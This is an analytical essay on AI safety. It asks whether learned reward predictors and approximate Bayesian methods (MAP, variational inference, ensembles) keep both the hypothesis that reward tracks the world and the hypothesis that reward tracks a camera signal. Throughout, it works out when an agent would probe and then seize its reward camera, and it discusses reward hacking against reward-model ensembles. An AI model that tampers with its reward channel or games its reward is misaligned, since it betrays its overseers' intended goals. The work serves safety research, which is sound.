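Many practical agents plan with a learned world model. In reinforcement learning, according to Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, this often means a transition function, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a reward predictor. DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without knowing the rules, using a model that predicts only what matters for planning. The Dreamer agents learn their behaviour inside sequences that the model imagines. Successors from 2025 still train policies inside a learned model. A basic agent of this kind has one reward predictor with one set of weights, so its forecast for each imagined state is a single number. (Some agents train several models at once, which changes the picture.)

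Developers usually find the weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts them in small steps to reduce the prediction error on random batches of data. *MCMC* (2025) describes how SGD can do MAP estimation by following the gradient of the posterior instead of the gradient of the error alone. The output is again a point estimate, but the candidates are now all possible settings of the weights, most of which correspond to neither the world hypothesis nor the signal hypothesis.

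A toy predictor with two weights shows what can happen. Let b be the number on the box and c the number the camera reads, and let the prediction be

predicted reward = u × b + v × c

The world hypothesis is u = 1, v = 0, and the signal hypothesis is u = 0, v = 1. In all the training data b equals c, so any u and v that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Gradient descent changes u and v by the same amount at every step because their inputs are always equal, so the difference between them stays constant. If both start at 0, both end at 0.5. If a card reading 1 is then put in front of the camera while the box displays 0.3, the predictor gives 0.65, whereas the world hypothesis gives 0.3 and the signal hypothesis gives 1.

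Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification, meaning that many solutions perform equally well in training but differ elsewhere. More data of the same kind would not help, since every new reward has b equal to c. MAP estimation with a bell-shaped prior centred on zero also arrives at 0.5 and 0.5, because that pair has the smallest weights of the pairs that fit the data. So a point estimate can be a blend of the two hypotheses rather than either one.

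The agent's behavior then depends on small design choices. Suppose that seizing the camera leaves it reading 1 for 95 steps while the box falls to 0. With equal weights, the predicted value of seizing is 47.5, less than the 80 for working, so the agent works. If a programmer doubles the scale of the camera's input, gradient descent from zero gives the camera 80% of the influence. The predicted value of seizing rises to 76, and the agent still works. If the programmer triples the scale instead, the camera's share becomes 90%, the predicted value rises to 85.5, and the agent seizes the camera. All three versions predict the training rewards perfectly.

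A real network has far more weights and can adjust its predictions in more complicated ways, so this arithmetic is only a guide. Its internal state may not record the box and the camera separately. A model like MuZero's, which learns only what planning requires, could represent a single quantity, "the number", because the two had always matched. The ambiguity would then be in the transition function, which could treat holding up a card as changing the number or as leaving it the same.

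### Whether training resembles a draw from the posterior

If training picked networks the way MAP estimation picks hypotheses, repeated runs of the same design would all give the same answer. If it instead drew them at random from the posterior, the share of agents that seized without probing would be about p. At p = 0.2, a developer who trained 100 agents from different random starts would get about 20 of these and 80 that worked, and testing one of the 80 would reveal little about the other agents.

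There is fairly good evidence from small problems that training resembles such a draw. For each experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained between 10,000 and a million networks on a two-way classification task, such as sorting images or film reviews, and stopped each one once it made no errors on the training data. They treated each pattern of answers on the test items as a function and counted how often training produced it. The frequencies closely tracked estimates of the Bayesian posterior, which spanned hundreds of orders of magnitude. The choice of optimiser, batch size and architecture made smaller but measurable differences.

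Sampling from the posterior also favours different solutions than taking its peak. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that sampling tends to land in broad regions of good weights, which hold more total probability, even if the single best point lies in a narrow region. An agent could therefore favour the signal hypothesis under one method and its rival under the other, depending on how many settings of the weights express the signal hypothesis.

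Later work puts limits on the resemblance between training and posterior sampling. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, call the claim that training samples exactly from the posterior "likely false for real-world neural networks". Adding the right noise to SGD would make it true in principle, but only after unrealistically long training. They find a weaker version reasonable, in which the chance that training ends in a region of good weights is proportional to that region's prior probability. This would make p a frequency if the two hypotheses occupied separate regions. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, likewise find that the late stage of training resembles a posterior adjusted for which weights training can reach. A hypothesis could therefore have high prior probability and still be hard to reach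 from where training starts.

The study closest to the box measures performance only where the data do not determine the answer. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analysed networks that reconstruct a hidden matrix (a grid of numbers with a simple structure) from too few measurements to determine it. Every solution that fits the measurements agrees with the truth on any combination of them, so they scored the networks on directions at right angles to all the measurements. (In the toy predictor, the data lie along the line b = c, and the card moves the agent off that line.) They compared gradient descent with drawing random weights until a set fits, which amounts to a single draw from the posterior. For a broad class of networks, they proved that the random draw gets worse as the network gets wider, until it does no better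 than weights chosen without looking at the data. For linear networks, greater depth improves the draw until it is perfect. Gradient descent did well throughout their experiments.

So the resemblance can break down in the directions that matter here, depending on the network's shape. None of these experiments trained a reward predictor and then examined its forecasts for tampered states. Until someone does, it seems unsafe to use a calculation of p to predict how a trained agent will behave near its camera.

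### Planning against a wrong model

A planner makes the errors of a reward predictor worse because it searches for the states with the highest forecasts. Suppose the predictor's errors across 1,000 unfamiliar states average zero and are typically about 0.1 in size. The largest overestimate will be about 0.3, so the planner could choose a state that is forecast to yield 0.9 but really yields 0.6 over honest work that yields 0.8.

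The toy predictor can also forecast rewards above 1, the maximum under either hypothesis. If its weights start at u = −1.5 and v = 1.5, training takes them to −1 and 2, which add up to 1. The predictor then forecasts a reward of 2 when the camera reads 1 and the box displays 0. The planner would pursue this outcome, so it would have a reason to make the world worse as well as to seize the camera. With the weights reversed, the highest forecast comes when the box displays 1 and the camera reads 0, so the agent would try to improve the world while holding a 0 in front of its camera.

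That last agent would receive a reward of 0 where it expected 2. It would have tested the hypotheses without planning to, and the only weights that fit both the old data and the new reward are u = 0 and v = 1, the signal hypothesis. An agent with a single reward predictor can therefore accidentally run the experiment that a MAP agent choosing between two distinct hypotheses never runs. Its operators might also regain some of the warning they had lost.

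*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general theory of such mistakes. It compares two transition models under a fixed reward function and calls them exploitable if some policy is better than another under one model but worse under the other. The box fits this definition if "the number" is a single quantity in the agent's model. Under the signal hypothesis, a card changes the number, and seizing beats working by 95 to 80. Under the world hypothesis, the card does not change the number, and working beats seizing by 80 to 0.

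By the main theorem, exploitation is almost unavoidable when the set of policies available to the agent contains an open region, meaning that from some policy the agent can adjust its action probabilities slightly in every direction and stay within the set. Any two models are then exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them values every policy the same. In the proof, if some small change improves a policy under one model and worsens it under the other, a step in that direction and a step in the opposite direction give two policies that the models rank oppositely. This can be avoided only if the same changes count as improvements under both models throughout the region, and the paper shows that the models must then agree on every ranking. The result still holds when the agent is restricted to nearly optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones.

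Many of these reversals would be too small to matter. The paper therefore defines a safe horizon, within which no pair of policies can be ranked in opposite orders by more than a tolerance ε under both models:

H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here rewards lie between 0 and 1, H is roughly the agent's effective planning horizon in steps, and δ is the largest difference between the two models' predictions for any state and action. With a tolerance of 15, the amount by which seizing beats working under the signal hypothesis, a δ of 0.001 gives a safe horizon of about 131 steps. But δ is a worst case over all states, including those the agent has never visited, so accuracy on past data doesn't guarantee that δ is small. The two hypotheses about the card agree everywhere in training but disagree completely once the card is up, so δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 16 steps.

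If the error is in the reward predictor, the corresponding problem is reward hacking, in which two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. The same theorem covers this case for large policy sets. When the set of policies is finite, under mild conditions a reward function can differ from the true one without reversing any of its rankings, but transition models have no such guarantee. Even for rewards, the result shows only that such a function exists and gives no reason to think training would find it.

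This theory is a limited guide to safety because it measures a model against what really happens. In the box example, reward really does follow the camera, so a perfect model would leave the planner nothing to exploit but would still lead it to seize. The MAP agent works at p = 0.4 because its model is wrong about the card.

### Whether certainty about the goal holds an agent back

Cohen doubts that very advanced agents would keep a single account of their goal. The DeepMind researchers who reviewed the argument asked why a trained agent would pursue reward at all. It might misgeneralise by learning another goal that coincided with reward during training, and then it might not tamper with the reward channel. Cohen answered that the choice between the box and the camera is itself a question of how a goal generalises. Cohen agreed that an agent fully convinced of the world hypothesis would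 not tamper. Cohen does not consider this misgeneralisation, because the world hypothesis is a valid interpretation of the past rewards. But Cohen expects certainty about any one account to limit a very advanced agent's performance in many contexts.

On the podcast Hear This Idea, an interviewer described a video game in which the true goal is to reach a star, but the star has always been on the right, so the agent may learn to go right instead. Cohen replied that when the star moves to the left, the agent should try whichever goal seems more plausible, see what reward it gets and adjust. An agent already sure that the goal is to go right fails to do this.

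Suppose an agent meets many ambiguities with the same payoffs as the box in the worked example, and its credences are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are accurate, so that a hypothesis with a credence of 0.3 is true three times in ten. The exact agent then averages about 86.5. The MAP agent averages about 75.6, which is worse than the 80 it would get by always working and never considering the rival hypothesis. A developer choosing agents by their results on such problems would quickly drop the MAP agent, which supports Cohen.

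The star game itself is weaker support, because a MAP agent that refits its model after each attempt goes right once, gets nothing and switches to the star. With fifty attempts, it loses only one. Point estimates do serious damage when a mistake is severe or irreversible, or when the agent can't see its reward and so never finds out it was wrong. Cohen acknowledged that in some experiments on misgeneralisation the agent may no longer receive reward, and took this as a reason to expect such agents to be of limited use.

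In the example of the box and the camera, the effect on performance depends on how performance is measured. An agent certain of the world hypothesis earns 80, while one that probes and then seizes earns 94. Training that includes chances to tamper and counts whatever arrives through the channel will favour the second agent. If the developers judge agents by what the box displays, the first does better, and its certainty looks to them like competence. So Cohen's claim seems right about ambiguities in general but doesn't settle this one.

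Misgeneralisation also does not offer the protection that the reviewers suggest in their question. A point estimate can just as easily make an agent certain of the signal hypothesis, or leave it with a blend of hypotheses that leads it to pursue the camera for other reasons. Cohen's objection also applies to agents that hold one hypothesis. This is a narrower group than agents with one network, because a network with fixed weights can still represent several hypotheses and choose among them as it receives rewards.

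## Variational approximations

Variational inference keeps a distribution over models instead of a single model. The designer chooses a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and an optimiser searches it for the member closest to the true posterior. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes the method as a scalable default for deep networks and notes that the restricted family introduces a systematic bias. When an agent has two explanations of its reward, this bias can erase one or add others that lie between them.

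"Closest" usually means having the smallest Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. It depends on which distribution comes first, so there are two versions. With q as the approximation,

reverse KL = average of ln(q / posterior), taken over q

forward KL = average of ln(posterior / q), taken over the posterior

Both are zero when q equals the posterior and positive otherwise. The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.

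Most methods use reverse KL, because it takes an average over q, which is easy to sample from. The posterior in the formula still contains P(data), the expensive sum over every hypothesis, but an identity removes the need to compute it:

ln P(data) = ELBO + reverse KL

ELBO = (average over q of ln P(data | model)) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The left side does not depend on q, so raising the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. Statisticians call P(data) the evidence. Reverse KL is never negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log of the evidence, hence its full name, the evidence lower bound.

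### When the approximation loses nothing

Suppose the agent's model contains an explicit variable with two values, "box" and "camera", and the approximation stores a probability r for "camera". If exact inference gives p, the reverse KL is

r ln(r / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r) / (1 − p))

which is zero only at r = p. The agent can therefore store p = 0.1 exactly. Because of the tie, ordinary rewards add the same amount to the ELBO whatever r is, and r stays at its prior value. This agent probes whenever an exact agent would.

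Approximating the rest of the model can still distort r. If the agent also has to approximate the other parameters separately under each hypothesis, the best r is proportional to p × e^(−misfit), where the misfit is the reverse KL of the fit under that hypothesis. If the fit under the signal hypothesis is worse by 1 nat, odds of 1 to 9 become about 1 to 24 and r falls to 0.039. That is below the threshold of 1/15, so the agent works instead of probing.

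*Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation* (2025) shows that if one part of a model has an exact formula given the rest, using the formula is at least as accurate as approximating that part separately. If the model has a variable for which of two reward hypotheses is true, that formula is Bayes' rule with two terms. An ordinary learned reward predictor has no such variable, so someone would first have to write both hypotheses into the model.

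### How a fit with one peak drops a hypothesis

In a neural network, the two hypotheses are more likely to be separate regions in the space of possible weights. Suppose the world region holds 0.9 of the posterior probability and the signal region holds 0.1, with almost nothing in between. The usual approximation is the mean-field Gaussian, which gives each weight an independent bell curve and so has a single peak.

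Inside a region that holds a share w of the probability, the posterior equals w × P, where P is the region's own distribution, scaled to add up to 1. If q lies entirely inside that region, then

reverse KL = average of ln(q / (w × P)) = KL(q ‖ P) − ln w

The first term measures how badly q matches the region's shape. If the match is perfect, only −ln w remains, which is 0.105 nats for the world hypothesis and 2.303 nats for the signal hypothesis. The best fit therefore covers the world region. Stretching q across both regions would fit much worse, because ln(q / posterior) is very large in the gap between them.

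Suppose the world hypothesis is at 0 on some scale and the signal hypothesis is at 1, and each region has a standard deviation of 0.05. A bell curve fitted to the world region puts about 10⁻²³ of its probability beyond the halfway point. The agent's credence in the signal hypothesis has effectively gone from 0.1 to 0, so the agent works without ever probing.

Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) prove in *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference* that if two regions are far enough apart in at least two weights, the best independent fit puts nearly all its probability on one of them. This holds for curves of any shape, not just bell curves, and for any algorithm used to find the fit. The two-weight reward predictor shows why. Suppose independent curves give u, the weight on the box, a 90% chance of being 1 and v, the weight on the camera, a 10% chance. Then there is a 9% chance that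 both are 1 and a 9% chance that both are 0, and these combinations get every past reward wrong. The signal hypothesis gets only 1%.

At p = 0.01, dropping the signal hypothesis adds only 0.01 nats to reverse KL. With 10,000 steps left, an agent using exact inference at that credence expects the probe to bring in about 19 extra units of reward, but the fitting procedure doesn't take potential reward gains into account.

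An agent's response to an accident depends on how it updates. Suppose a reflection on the lens produces a reward that is a thousand times as likely under the signal hypothesis, which moves the exact odds from 1:9 to 111:1. If the agent refits to its whole record, the best fit is now on the signal region, and the agent seizes, as an exact agent would. If it has discarded the old data and uses its last fit as the new prior, it may go on working, because that prior gives the signal hypothesis so little probability that a thousandfold increase in its odds may not be enough.

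### How shape can outweigh probability

If q matches both regions equally well, the world hypothesis has an advantage of 2.303 − 0.105 = 2.197 nats. If the mismatch is larger for its region than for the signal region by more than that, the best fit moves to the signal region, even though the signal hypothesis is only one-ninth as probable. Sheng and colleagues give the general rule that the fit switches regions when one region's weight is 1/(1 + e^(a₁ − a₀)), where a₀ is the mismatch for that region and a₁ is the mismatch for the other.

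A few correlated weights can produce such a mismatch. When two weights have a posterior correlation of 0.8, independent bell curves cannot represent it, and the reverse KL rises by 0.51 nats. Five such pairs in the world region and none in the signal region add 2.55 nats, enough to reverse the choice. A network has far more than ten weights, so differences in shape could easily outweigh the prior odds. The agent would then act as though p were 1 and seize without probing, even though the exact credence was 0.1.

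The optimiser may not find the best fit either. In Sheng and colleagues' example with two equal, well-separated peaks, the starting point determined which peak the fit settled on.

Independent curves can also create certainty when there is no gap between the hypotheses. With a broad prior, the two-weight predictor's posterior is a long ridge of blends that fit the data. Suppose each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1, the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the square of the box's number averages 0.25. The exact posterior gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.71, however many rewards arrive. The mean-field fit gives each weight a standard deviation of 0.02 after 100 rewards and 0.002 after 10,000. This fit is centred on the equal blend, so the agent becomes almost certain that the box and the camera each count for half. It values the probe at 79 and chooses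 to work instead. An exact agent with the same ridge would value the probe at about 93.

Battaglia (2026), in *Variational predictive resampling*, describes the same two faults, over-concentration and missed dependence between parameters, and proves for a simple Gaussian model that the gap between the variational approximation and the exact posterior never closes. Battaglia's remedy is to simulate future observations from the current fit, refit after each one and record where the parameters end up. This recovers the exact posterior in the Gaussian model. But if the first fit has dropped the signal region, the simulated rewards would presumably come from the world hypothesis, so the remedy may not bring the lost hypothesis back.

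### How a fit can invent hypotheses

Forward KL has the opposite fault. It takes its average over the posterior, so the penalty is very large if q gives almost no probability to a region that the posterior considers live. The fit therefore has to stretch over both hypotheses. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, treat the two KL directions as points on one scale, the alpha-divergence, in which low values favour the dominant peak and high values favour covering everything. (They also prove that small errors in either direction can seriously harm an agent that acts on samples from its posterior.)

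Let x be the camera's share of the predicted reward. The world hypothesis is then x = 0, and the signal hypothesis is x = 1. The bell curve with the lowest forward KL has the same mean and variance as the posterior. If the posterior has a weight of 0.9 in a narrow region around x = 0 and 0.1 in a narrow region around x = 1, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3.

About 29% of this curve's probability lies between x = 0.25 and x = 0.75, on blends that match neither hypothesis. Another 12% lies below −0.25, where a higher camera reading means a lower reward. The range above 0.75, around the signal hypothesis, gets only 1.5% instead of 10%.

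A planner using this curve values seizing at 9.5, the same as the exact agent, because the means match. But it undervalues the probe. Holding up the card would reveal x, and seizing is worthwhile only if x exceeds about 0.84. The exact agent values this information at 1.5. The blended agent values it at 0.06, because it considers x unlikely to exceed 0.84 and expects that any excess would probably be small. Holding up the card reduces the reward by 1, so the blended agent works without probing first.

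The blended agent would need a credence of about 0.21 before probing, while the exact agent needs 0.067. Still, forward KL weakens the signal hypothesis but does not eliminate it. With 10,000 steps left and p = 0.1, the blended agent would expect the probe to gain about 9 units, compared with nearly 200 for the exact agent, and would still use the card.

Blends can also predict badly in ordinary use, since averaging the weights of two good networks seldom gives a good network. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) compared forward-KL and reverse-KL training on posteriors over small networks, and in one test the prediction error was about 31 with forward KL and 0.4 with reverse KL. The tie between the box and the camera is unusual because every blend predicts the past rewards perfectly, so bad predictions would not reveal the blend.

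### How far real variational posteriors depart from careful sampling

The best available check is Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which explores the posterior by simulating a particle that moves across it. Given enough time, HMC samples from the exact posterior, but it takes a great deal of compute. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) ran HMC on modern networks and compared the results with those of methods that need less compute. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the mean-field fit predicted the same class as HMC for 88.75% of test images, compared with 91.52% for an ensemble of separately trained networks and 94.01% for a second HMC run. The average distance from HMC's predicted probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.136, 0.115 and 0.074 respectively. HMC is an imperfect reference, since the two runs differed on 6% of images, but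 the mean-field fit was clearly further off.

More recent work mostly agrees. A review from July 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, concludes that approximations that need little computation often differ substantially from HMC. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, call fully independent families too restrictive and argue for replacing them with sampling, which now takes about as long as the initial training. They cite an image network with 11 million weights on which sampling beat variational inference. They also say that exploring the posterior sufficiently is one of the field's main unsolved problems, so a sampler might miss the second region too. However, *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that variational inference gave better uncertainty estimates overall than Monte Carlo sampling in its experiments, even though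 it tends to concentrate on one peak.

I don't think any of these comparisons settles the question for the box. They score predictions on data much like the training data, and a camera with a card in front of it is outside that range. A fit could therefore match HMC on every ordinary input after losing one of the hypotheses. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* gives a curve-fitting example in which four methods, including mean-field inference, gave similar uncertainty within the range of the training data, but their built-in assumptions determined the answer outside it.

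Independent weights may be less of a restriction than they look. In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal prove that deep networks with mean-field weights can produce distributions over functions similar to those of shallower networks with complex weight posteriors. In the box example, one weight could work as a switch. If it is positive, later layers pass on the camera's reading, and otherwise they pass on the box's number. A bell curve with mean −1.28 and standard deviation 1 is positive 10% of the time, so a fit with one peak could hold p = 0.1 after all. Training would leave the curve at its prior, because the switch makes no difference to any past reward. A deep network could represent this, but I know of no evidence that training builds such a switch.

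### Families with room for both hypotheses

A richer family can have several peaks and so represent both hypotheses, but the fit may still miss one. Fogliani, Loureiro and Gabrié (2026), in *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse*, fitted a mixture of two bell curves to a target with two peaks, weighted 0.8 and 0.2, in 512 dimensions. Under reverse KL, both curves ended up on the heavier peak, even when they started wide enough to cover both peaks. The same happened with normalizing flows, which are neural networks that reversibly transform a simple bell curve into a complicated distribution.

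Annealing prevented the collapse. The optimiser first fits a flattened version of the target, in which the peaks merge, and then gradually restores the original. While the target is flat, the two curves move apart, so each can settle on a different peak. The target has to be restored slowly, and starting from a flatter one helps only if the schedule is also longer.

Sheng and colleagues instead fit the approximation in rotated coordinates. On data from 272 eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser, the exact posterior had two equal peaks. The mean-field fit assigned the second peak a probability of 0.000, and the rotated fit assigned it 0.302 on average, compared with a true value of 0.5.

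Errors of that size would matter little to the agent in the example, because it probes over a wide range of credences. Fogliani and colleagues' main experiments fixed the two curves' weights at one half each, and an agent that did the same would treat p = 0.1 as 0.5 and still use the card. Keeping the second peak therefore matters more than getting its weight right, and it restores the behaviour that Cohen and colleagues predict. An engineer who improves the agent's inference for good reasons could also restore its motive to test the camera.

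Changing the objective may work as well as changing the schedule. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) replaces reverse KL with a criterion based on the slope of the log posterior, and its mixture family recovered a three-dimensional target with two peaks. The paper attributes the standard method's poorer result on this target to mode collapse.

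Amortized inference trains a network once to turn any data set into an approximate posterior. In *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), an amortized flow recovered a posterior with eight peaks arranged in a circle almost as accurately as Monte Carlo sampling. But *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* notes that samplers trained with reverse KL often cover only a few peaks, even when they can represent many. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) build a hypothesis piece by piece and aim to produce each one in proportion to its posterior weight. If one of the pieces were the choice between "box" and "camera", a well-trained GFlowNet would choose "camera" 10% of the time. However, it could learn the weight of "camera" only if it encountered that option during training.

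*Variational bagging* (2025) keeps the simple family and approximates posteriors with several peaks by combining many fits, each to a different random resample of the data. This works less well when the data don't favour either hypothesis. The box and the camera agree in every resample, so the odds stay at 1 to 9. If the regions are equally easy to match, every fit that reaches the optimum drops the signal hypothesis. Any variety among the fits would have to come from the optimiser's different starting points.

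## Ensembles and particle filters

An ensemble is a finite set of separately trained models whose disagreement is used as a measure of uncertainty. Unlike a single bell curve, it can represent two unrelated explanations without assigning probability to those in between. But a small ensemble can represent only a few credences. With five models, the share that match the signal hypothesis must be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

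### An ideal ensemble

Suppose training is good enough that each ensemble member is an independent draw from the exact posterior. At p = 0.1, each member has a 0.9 chance of holding the world hypothesis, so the chance that none of M members holds the signal hypothesis is 0.9^M. Suppose also that the agent uses the share of members holding the signal hypothesis as its credence in that hypothesis, and otherwise plans like the exact agent, probing whenever the share is between 1/15 and 79/80.

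| Members | Chance that none holds the signal hypothesis | Chance that the agent probes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.88 |

The chance of probing dips because one member in 20 gives a credence of only 0.05, which is below the threshold of 1/15. An agent with 20 members needs at least two that hold the signal hypothesis to probe, and 27% of the time it has exactly one. The chance falls most sharply between 14 and 16 members, where one member stops being enough.

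At p = 0.1, an exact agent always runs the test, but an agent with an ensemble of five skips it more often than not. An ensemble can also cause a test that exact inference would not. At p = 0.05, the exact agent works instead of testing, but there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five members holds the signal hypothesis. If one does, the agent assigns that hypothesis a credence of at least 0.2 and uses the card. Two agents with the same design and data can therefore behave differently because of chance during training. Ordinary rewards give no evidence to correct the error, because of the tie.

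With 10,000 steps left, the threshold for probing is about 0.0005, so in any ensemble of realistic size, one member holding the rival hypothesis is enough to trigger it. The dip therefore disappears, but the ensemble must still contain such a member. At p = 0.01, a five-member ensemble does so only 5% of the time, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 members. With this long a future, an exact agent would probe even at a tiny credence, but a small ensemble will usually give the hypothesis zero credence.

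### Why real members resemble one another

Developers usually give every ensemble member the same architecture and much the same data. They often start all the members from one model pretrained on a large general collection of text or images. The members may then differ only in a few random starting weights and the order of their training data.

In the two-weight reward predictor, those differences have almost no effect. Training preserves the difference between each member's two starting weights, so if the starting weights are typically within 0.01 of zero, every member ends up close to the equal blend and the agent keeps working. Shuffling the data or giving each member a different sample of it does not make the members differ much more, because the tie holds in every sample.

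Shared pretraining could also push all the members towards the same hypothesis. Suppose that half the time a shared influence determines which hypothesis they all hold, with a 10% chance that it is the signal hypothesis. The rest of the time they are independent. An agent with five members then works 74.5% of the time, probes 20.5% of the time and seizes the camera without testing 5% of the time. Five independent members would all hold the signal hypothesis only once in 100,000 cases. Correlation makes testing rarer and seizing the camera without testing much more common. Adding members doesn't remove the 5%, since the same influence affects the new members too.

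### Experiments with reward-model ensembles

The best measurements of how much ensemble members differ come from work on language models. A reward model is a network that scores a response by how much people would probably like it. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then train a language model to score well. The language model may learn to produce responses that score highly without being good, a form of reward hacking often called overoptimization. An ensemble of reward models should reduce this problem if its members overrate different responses.

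Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested the idea with five reward models trained on the same data from the same pretrained base. The models differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges, and in some runs the researchers flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. When the ensemble picked the best of up to 12,500 responses, final quality was about 30% higher than with a single reward model if the labels were clean, and about 75% higher if they were noisy. With noisy labels, averaging the members' scores still led to overoptimization, but more cautious ways of combining them did not.

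Even members this similar disagreed when a language model searched for high scores. With clean labels, the variance among them almost tripled as the language model trained on their average. Results improved noticeably with a fourth member, but a fifth usually added little. This suggests that a handful of members is enough to catch common errors in a reward model. Covering a rare hypothesis can take many more. If its probability is p = 0.1, even ideal members would need to number 29 for a 95% chance that at least one represents it.

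In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) also varied the pretraining. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five networks with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each network five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 were about equally accurate on familiar data. Two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 new responses was best. Models from the same run tended to overrate the same responses.

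In one summarisation task, using an ensemble of reward models modestly improved the results, more so when its members were pretrained separately. The researchers used the largest reward models to select responses and measured how often the selected response beat one from the original language model. An ensemble of five separately pretrained members won 90% of the time, an ensemble that shared its pretraining won 87.3%, and a single model won 85.3%.

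Separate pretraining did not remove the errors shared by all the members. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against such an ensemble, the share of its answers in list format rose to about 50%, compared with only about 8% of the answers people preferred. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. In each case every member rated the change as an improvement. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. A card in front of the camera is also far from the training data, so members could agree about it without evidence.

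An ensemble may lose little further diversity when its members share more of the network. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three small output layers on one shared network performed about as well as three separate reward models. This may be because the separate models were already much alike.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and finds that the model's size and the network it starts from matter most. It recommends starting from a network already tuned for reward modelling. This may well improve accuracy, but if every ensemble member starts from the same tuned network, they could all inherit its mistakes. The comparison uses human preference data, so it would not reveal a shared mistake about situations missing from the data.

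Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained a language model against the average score of three reward models. They varied how closely an earlier stage of training had kept the model to its original behaviour. The setting with the most disagreement among the reward models (2.09, compared with 1.80 in the loosest setting) also had the highest measured reward hacking. The disagreement did not protect against hacking, because the average does not take it into account. This is weak evidence, since the study had only three settings and the gap it used to detect hacking was negative for most of the training.

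### What the members disagree about

The ensemble members in these experiments disagree about what people want, but none of them represents the possibility that the score itself is the goal. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) averages ten reward models, and *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses the spread among several estimates of an action's long-run value. A larger or better-used ensemble of this kind would still measure only disagreement about what people want.

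Two ensembles for the box show that members can disagree about ordinary rewards without disagreeing about the effect of a card, and vice versa. In the first, all five members hold the world hypothesis but forecast different rewards for a new way of working, from 0.6 to 1. The agent looks very uncertain, but all its members predict that a card will not change the reward, so it has no reason to hold one up. In the second, all five members forecast 0.8 for ordinary work, and one of them predicts that a card reading 1 would bring a reward of 1. This agent looks certain if judged by its forecasts of ordinary rewards, but its credence in the signal hypothesis is 0.2 and it will probe.

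A reward-model ensemble is also separate from the agent's beliefs, because the agent is the language model and the ensemble is part of the channel that delivers its reward. The language model's world hypothesis might be that reward measures how much people like a response, and its signal hypothesis might be that reward is the ensemble's average score. Adding reward models makes the channel harder to exploit but doesn't show which hypothesis the language model has learned, if it has learned either. The experiments are therefore good evidence about how similar trained networks are, but only indirect evidence about whether an agent would keep both hypotheses.

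### Forcing members to differ

If training does not produce enough variety among the ensemble's members, designers can add it, for example by giving each member a randomized prior, a random function that stays fixed during training. The member's forecast is the sum of this function and a trainable network. The network learns to cancel the random function's errors only where there are data, so the members still differ where there are none.

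In the two-weight predictor, suppose each ensemble member has a fixed random weight on the box and another on the camera, both with a standard deviation of 1, and its trainable weights start at zero. Training doesn't change the random difference between the member's total weights on the box and the camera, so the camera's share of the influence varies among members with a standard deviation of about 0.71, as in the exact posterior. With five such members, the agent probes about 80% of the time, compared with never when all the members start near zero.

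*RewardUQ* similarly penalizes each ensemble member for moving its weights away from their starting values. In the toy predictor, such a penalty preserves the difference between the two weights. The more common penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero, shrinks that difference until every member reaches the equal blend. The routine choice of penalty to prevent overfitting could therefore determine whether the agent ever tests its camera. But the members in *RewardUQ* are small networks that all take the output of one pretrained model as input. If that model combined the box and the camera into a single number, no amount of randomness in the members could separate them.

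Another method trains members to fit the known rewards while disagreeing as much as possible on unlabelled cases, where no reward is given. Suppose the designers supply a case in which a picture of a card reading 1 is in front of the camera while the box displays 0.3, and require forecasts to stay between 0 and 1. Two members that disagree as much as possible will forecast 1 and 0. The first has learned the signal hypothesis, but the second has learned neither hypothesis, because the world hypothesis would forecast 0.3. Adding a case in which the box displays 1 and the camera reads 0 fixes this. The two hypotheses are then the only pair of weights that disagrees as much as possible while keeping forecasts between 0 and 1.

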